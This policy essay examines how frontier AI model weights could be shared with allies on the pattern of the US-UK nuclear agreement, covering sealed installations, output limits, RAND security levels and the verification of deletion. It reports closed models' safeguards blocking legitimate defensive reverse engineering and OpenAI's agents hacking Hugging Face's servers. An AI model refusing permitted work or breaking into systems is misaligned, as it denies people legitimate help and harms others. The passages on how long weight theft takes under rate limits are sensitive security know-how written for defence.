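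The remedies work better together. An agreement between governments could set the common rules and promise consultation before any suspension. A contract could pay the company, and a licence could let the file leave the country. Together they would not need Congress to take anyone's property, so they could be ready much sooner than a new law. They would still depend on a willing company and on presidents who kept the promise to consult.

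The governments have not gone nearly that far. The White House's September 2025 memorandum of understanding with Britain covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. It records what the two governments "intend" to do together, which is the usual wording of non-binding documents.

### The case against nuclear comparisons

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz make the best case that AI policy should not follow nuclear models at all in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, that no scarce ingredient lets a government control who has it, and that its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

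Critics of the nuclear analogy mainly object to the idea of an international agency or a non-proliferation treaty for AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* criticised the same idea in 2023. Some of their argument therefore doesn't apply to the Agreement, which is neither an inspection system nor a worldwide ban. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the researcher Boudreaux thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. The US and UK would not need the US and China to reach a similar point before agreeing to share model weights.

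The point about gradual value is the easiest to answer. Britain already had the bomb when it signed the Agreement, so the exchange concerned improvements of the kind that Kahn and Horowitz consider typical of AI. Britain valued them enough to give up one of its own designs.

The point about general use is much stronger. The agreement's purpose limit transfers badly to model weights because the same models also serve as ordinary office software, and rules written for warheads suit such software poorly. A sharing agreement could be limited to models that developers withhold from general release, as Anthropic withheld Mythos. But the list of covered models would then change every few months, and the two governments would have to keep agreeing on it.

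The evidence on scarcity is mixed. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) supports the critics, arguing that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and more people have reason to acquire it. But the best closed models still had an advantage over Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a test of whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software, the strongest closed models gained full control of the program in about twenty cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, which it completed once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. An ally that received one of those closed models would have had a real advantage, though perhaps only for part of a year. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate can still be worthwhile if it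 covers each new model automatically, but not if every model needs its own negotiation.

Kahn and Horowitz also contrast technical knowledge, which anyone can copy, with nuclear technology, which depends on rare materials. The Agreement covers both, but its rules for designs worked when plutonium was scarce. A thief who copies a frontier model needs only enough computers to run it, and can rent them.

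## Where could shared weights be kept, and what could be verified?

Stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen blueprints of an American warhead, because running a model takes little more than computers, while building a warhead takes plutonium and factories. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggests that an expert might work this out from the weights. RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

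AI chips, like plutonium, are hard to make. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. On that measure, governments could control chips more easily than nuclear equipment. But Belfield is mainly concerned with training, which takes a huge number of chips, and a thief who has the weights does not need to train the model. A single server with eight recent chips, each with about 200 gigabytes of memory, can hold a one-terabyte model.

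Scarce chips limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model. One server might be enough for a small gang attacking a company, but running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. The governments most able to steal a frontier model already have data centres. They can also run one stolen model after another on the same chips, whereas each new warhead needs its own plutonium. Scarce chips therefore limit the use of stolen weights less than scarce plutonium limited the use of stolen warhead designs. Security also depends on where the weights are kept and who controls the machines that run them.

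### Four arrangements

In the table below, the supplier is the AI company, which has to obey American export orders.

| Arrangement | Who can copy the weights? | Who can modify the model? | Who can switch it off? | What does the ally lose if Washington withdraws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use over a network from US servers | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | The model, at once |
| US-controlled installation on allied soil | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | The model, at once, but not the building |
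| Sealed installation run by the ally | Supplier, if the hardware works as intended | The ally, with software the supplier approves | The ally, and the supplier if the keys expire | Updates at once, and the model when the keys expire |
| Unrestricted copy | Both | Both, each on its own copy | Only the ally | Updates |

Network access is the easiest kind to cut off. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at other firms had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks, but that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and nobody took the weights. For the supplier, this is a strong argument for hosted access, but allies learned in June that the company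 could cut them off in the same way.

Hosted models also come with the supplier's safeguards, which can obstruct legitimate defence work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. Their safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so it used open models instead. An allied government could face the same problem during an attack unless the supplier had already given it a less restricted version.

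A US-controlled installation on allied soil would resemble Project E, in which American personnel guarded American bombs on British airfields. Australia is building a similar arrangement with its A$2 billion cloud platform for Top Secret work, due in 2027, which will be in Australia but operated by Amazon's cloud business. Merchant warns that American ownership gives Washington "jurisdictional hooks" it could use to direct the operator. Australian law and the contract would offer some ways to resist, but these might not succeed. Australia has no second platform at that level of secrecy.

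American custody of the weights could be stronger than American custody of the bombs was under Project E. Once a loaded British aircraft took off, its crew had a working bomb. If British police seized a data centre, they would find encrypted drives and could not use the weights without the keys or a way into the running chips.

An unrestricted copy is closest to the British-built warheads, whose use Britain controls even though it relies on American designs and parts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, described open-weight models to CBS News as ones "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". A government with its own copy would have the same freedom, but it would still depend on American-designed chips when the old ones wore out. It would also have to trust the model's developer, because even a model that runs locally may behave maliciously if the developer was untrustworthy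 (ekr 2026, a working draft on AI security policy).

### How a sealed installation would work

In a sealed installation, the ally's staff would run the machines but could not read the weights. This relies on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside hardware that even its operator cannot inspect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, describes the chips this would need.

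The supplier encrypts the weights and sends them to the ally, perhaps on drives. The manufacturer has put a secret identity in each AI chip at the site. To get the key to the weights, the chip must send a signed report of what software it is running. If the supplier has approved that software, it releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in its own memory, which the surrounding computer cannot read. The ally can send questions and receive answers, but none of the approved programs can copy out the weights.

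The governments would have to decide who approves software. If only the supplier does, Britain cannot fine-tune the model without its permission. If both must approve, neither can install a program that the other has not seen, much as launching a Thor missile required both a British and an American key.

They would also have to decide how long a key lasts. With a ninety-day key, Washington could end the arrangement by declining to renew the key, and Britain would have up to three months to find a replacement. With a key that never expired, Britain could use the model for as long as the chips worked, which would be much closer to having an unrestricted copy.

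The hardware is not ready for this. In 2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step in protecting weights, but RAND judged it too immature for production. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, so that processor must be trustworthy too. An intruder might also combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. And manufacturers exclude physical attacks on the chip from the threats they promise to resist.

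Physical attack is a serious worry when the chips are in somebody else's building. The British government would have little reason to try it, since it would lose access to later models if the Americans found out, but that would not deter a foreign spy among the British staff. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. They warn that manufacturers need years to develop such features, so buyers have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

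Britain would also want to verify which model it had received. A supplier could install a weaker model than the one American departments use, and British staff could not open the file to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 the company had a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it to protect its own systems, but a similar check might assure Britain that it had the promised model, as long as the Americans let Britain compare the result with their own copy.

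### How long would a theft take?

The one-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model contains 8 trillion bits. Sending the whole file out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

An output limit exploits this difference. Engineers fit the only line out of the site with a device that cannot send data faster than a fixed rate. A limit built into the hardware holds even if an intruder has taken over every computer behind it undetected.

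Ordinary users would barely notice the limit, because written answers are tiny compared with the weights. A 500-word answer is roughly 3,000 bytes, or 24,000 bits, so a 1-megabit line can carry about 40 of them a second. That would be enough for 50,000 officials to ask twenty questions each in an eight-hour day, if they spread them out. A ministry that wanted video or very large amounts of computer code would need more capacity. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves the site.

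Ninety-three days may not be long enough to protect the weights, because a model that took three months to steal could still be ahead of the best open models. A thief who accepted some loss of quality could also store each parameter in half a byte instead of one and finish in about 46 days. But a thief who had to hide the theft in normal traffic, and could use only a tenth of the line's capacity, would need about two and a half years to copy the full file, and by then anyone could probably download a better model.

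Monitoring makes an output limit much more useful. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check a model's answers for hidden data. This check can slow a leak and help detect it, but cannot prevent it.

An output limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also does not stop distillation, which uses answers the limit permits. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three American security agencies accuse China-based companies of distilling US frontier models. A British official who wanted to help a competitor could likewise collect answers from a perfectly sealed installation, though a tight limit would slow this too.

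RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first group for a ministry whose staff mostly read text. The concern about legitimate use is more convincing for a company that serves millions of customers, because it has far more data to send.

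### RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe which attackers a site should be able to stop. An SL1 site should be able to stop amateurs. SL2 covers basic measures such as good password rules and email security, but does not deal with insiders.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Guarded data centres, and software that makes the weights hard to copy | Two |
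| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | Output limits in hardware, and confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, with protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information | Eight |

Most of the evidence on how well developers secure their weights comes from outsiders' estimates. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, including limits on outgoing data, though Anthropic enforces these in its network, not in hardware.

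Anthropic's statements are consistent with this. In May 2025 it described its protection of weights as a defence against non-state attackers. In its roadmap, it still hopes only to be highly protected against "most attackers".

In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out 262 controls that an organisation could put in place within six to 12 months. Its publication suggests that not every developer had already reached that level.

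Nobody claims to have reached SL5, which RAND called impossible in 2024. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had tried doing its main work in a prototype with extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on physical security to the same standard.

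Government sites have no public ratings. They probably have an advantage in buildings and people, since guards, isolated networks and vetted staff are already in place. The draft standard borrows American rules for secret facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. A site like Aldermaston could therefore be ahead of most AI companies in these respects, but it would have much less experience of running frontier models and would have to buy the same imperfect chips.

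RAND warns that strong protection of one copy does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If a British site holding a copy has an independent 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one theft is 11.8 per cent. If the British site is as weak as the company, the chance is 19 per cent. A careful ally would therefore add little risk as long as the company's own security remained the weaker of the two.

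### What classified networks already show

The Pentagon's agreements with seven AI companies are the best public evidence that closed models can run on classified networks. Merchant also mentions physically moving closed weights into classified environments as one way to give an ally some protection against a sudden cut-off. A company that can run its model on the Pentagon's classified networks could probably install one at a British site and keep it working without a connection to the company's servers.

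Each new version would need its own delivery. At the pace of the Mythos releases in 2026, that would have meant a shipment every two or three months. Somebody with a security clearance would also have to test each version after installation. If the model has no connection to the company's systems, the company cannot see how people use it and would have to rely on the customer's records, which an ally might not want to hand over.

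These deployments are weaker evidence for a sealed installation. Under American law, the Pentagon can punish an American employee who copies the weights, so the company does not have to rely entirely on the chips to protect them. In Australia, an American company will operate the machines. There is no public precedent for an allied ministry itself running a closed frontier model on hardware designed to deny the ministry access to the weights.

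### Can an ally prove that it has deleted a model?

If the agreement ended and Britain promised to delete its copy of the weights, American officials could watch British staff shred the drives and check the serial numbers against a list. They could not rule out another copy on an unlisted drive. Inspectors can check nuclear material against the accounts because it can be weighed and gives off radiation. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining the original would not show whether it had been copied, and a drive holding the copy would be easy to hide.

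A sealed installation would make deletion easier. If the site had only encrypted weights, destroying every key would make all the copies unreadable, including forgotten backups. But the Americans would have to be confident that nobody had ever extracted a key or the decrypted weights, and that would depend on how secure the chips had been throughout the agreement. If Britain held an unrestricted copy instead, the Americans would have to rely on Britain's assurance that it had deleted the weights.

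Nobody can prove that an ally has given up nuclear design knowledge either. Even if Britain had burned every blueprint of the Mark 28, its engineers would still have known why the design worked. The know-how behind AI models is similar. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that people can pass on some of it in a brief conversation, and that it generally does not exist as a single digital item that a company could lock away. Weights are different because nobody can memorize them. Reciting a trillion numbers at one a second would take more than 31,000 years. If Britain destroyed every copy of the weights, it would lose the model, though it would keep the answers it had saved and any smaller models it had trained on them.

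Weights go out of date much faster than warhead drawings, so for most models a supplier might accept a promise of deletion that it couldn't verify. It would be more cautious about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a copy left undeleted would be just as dangerous five years later.
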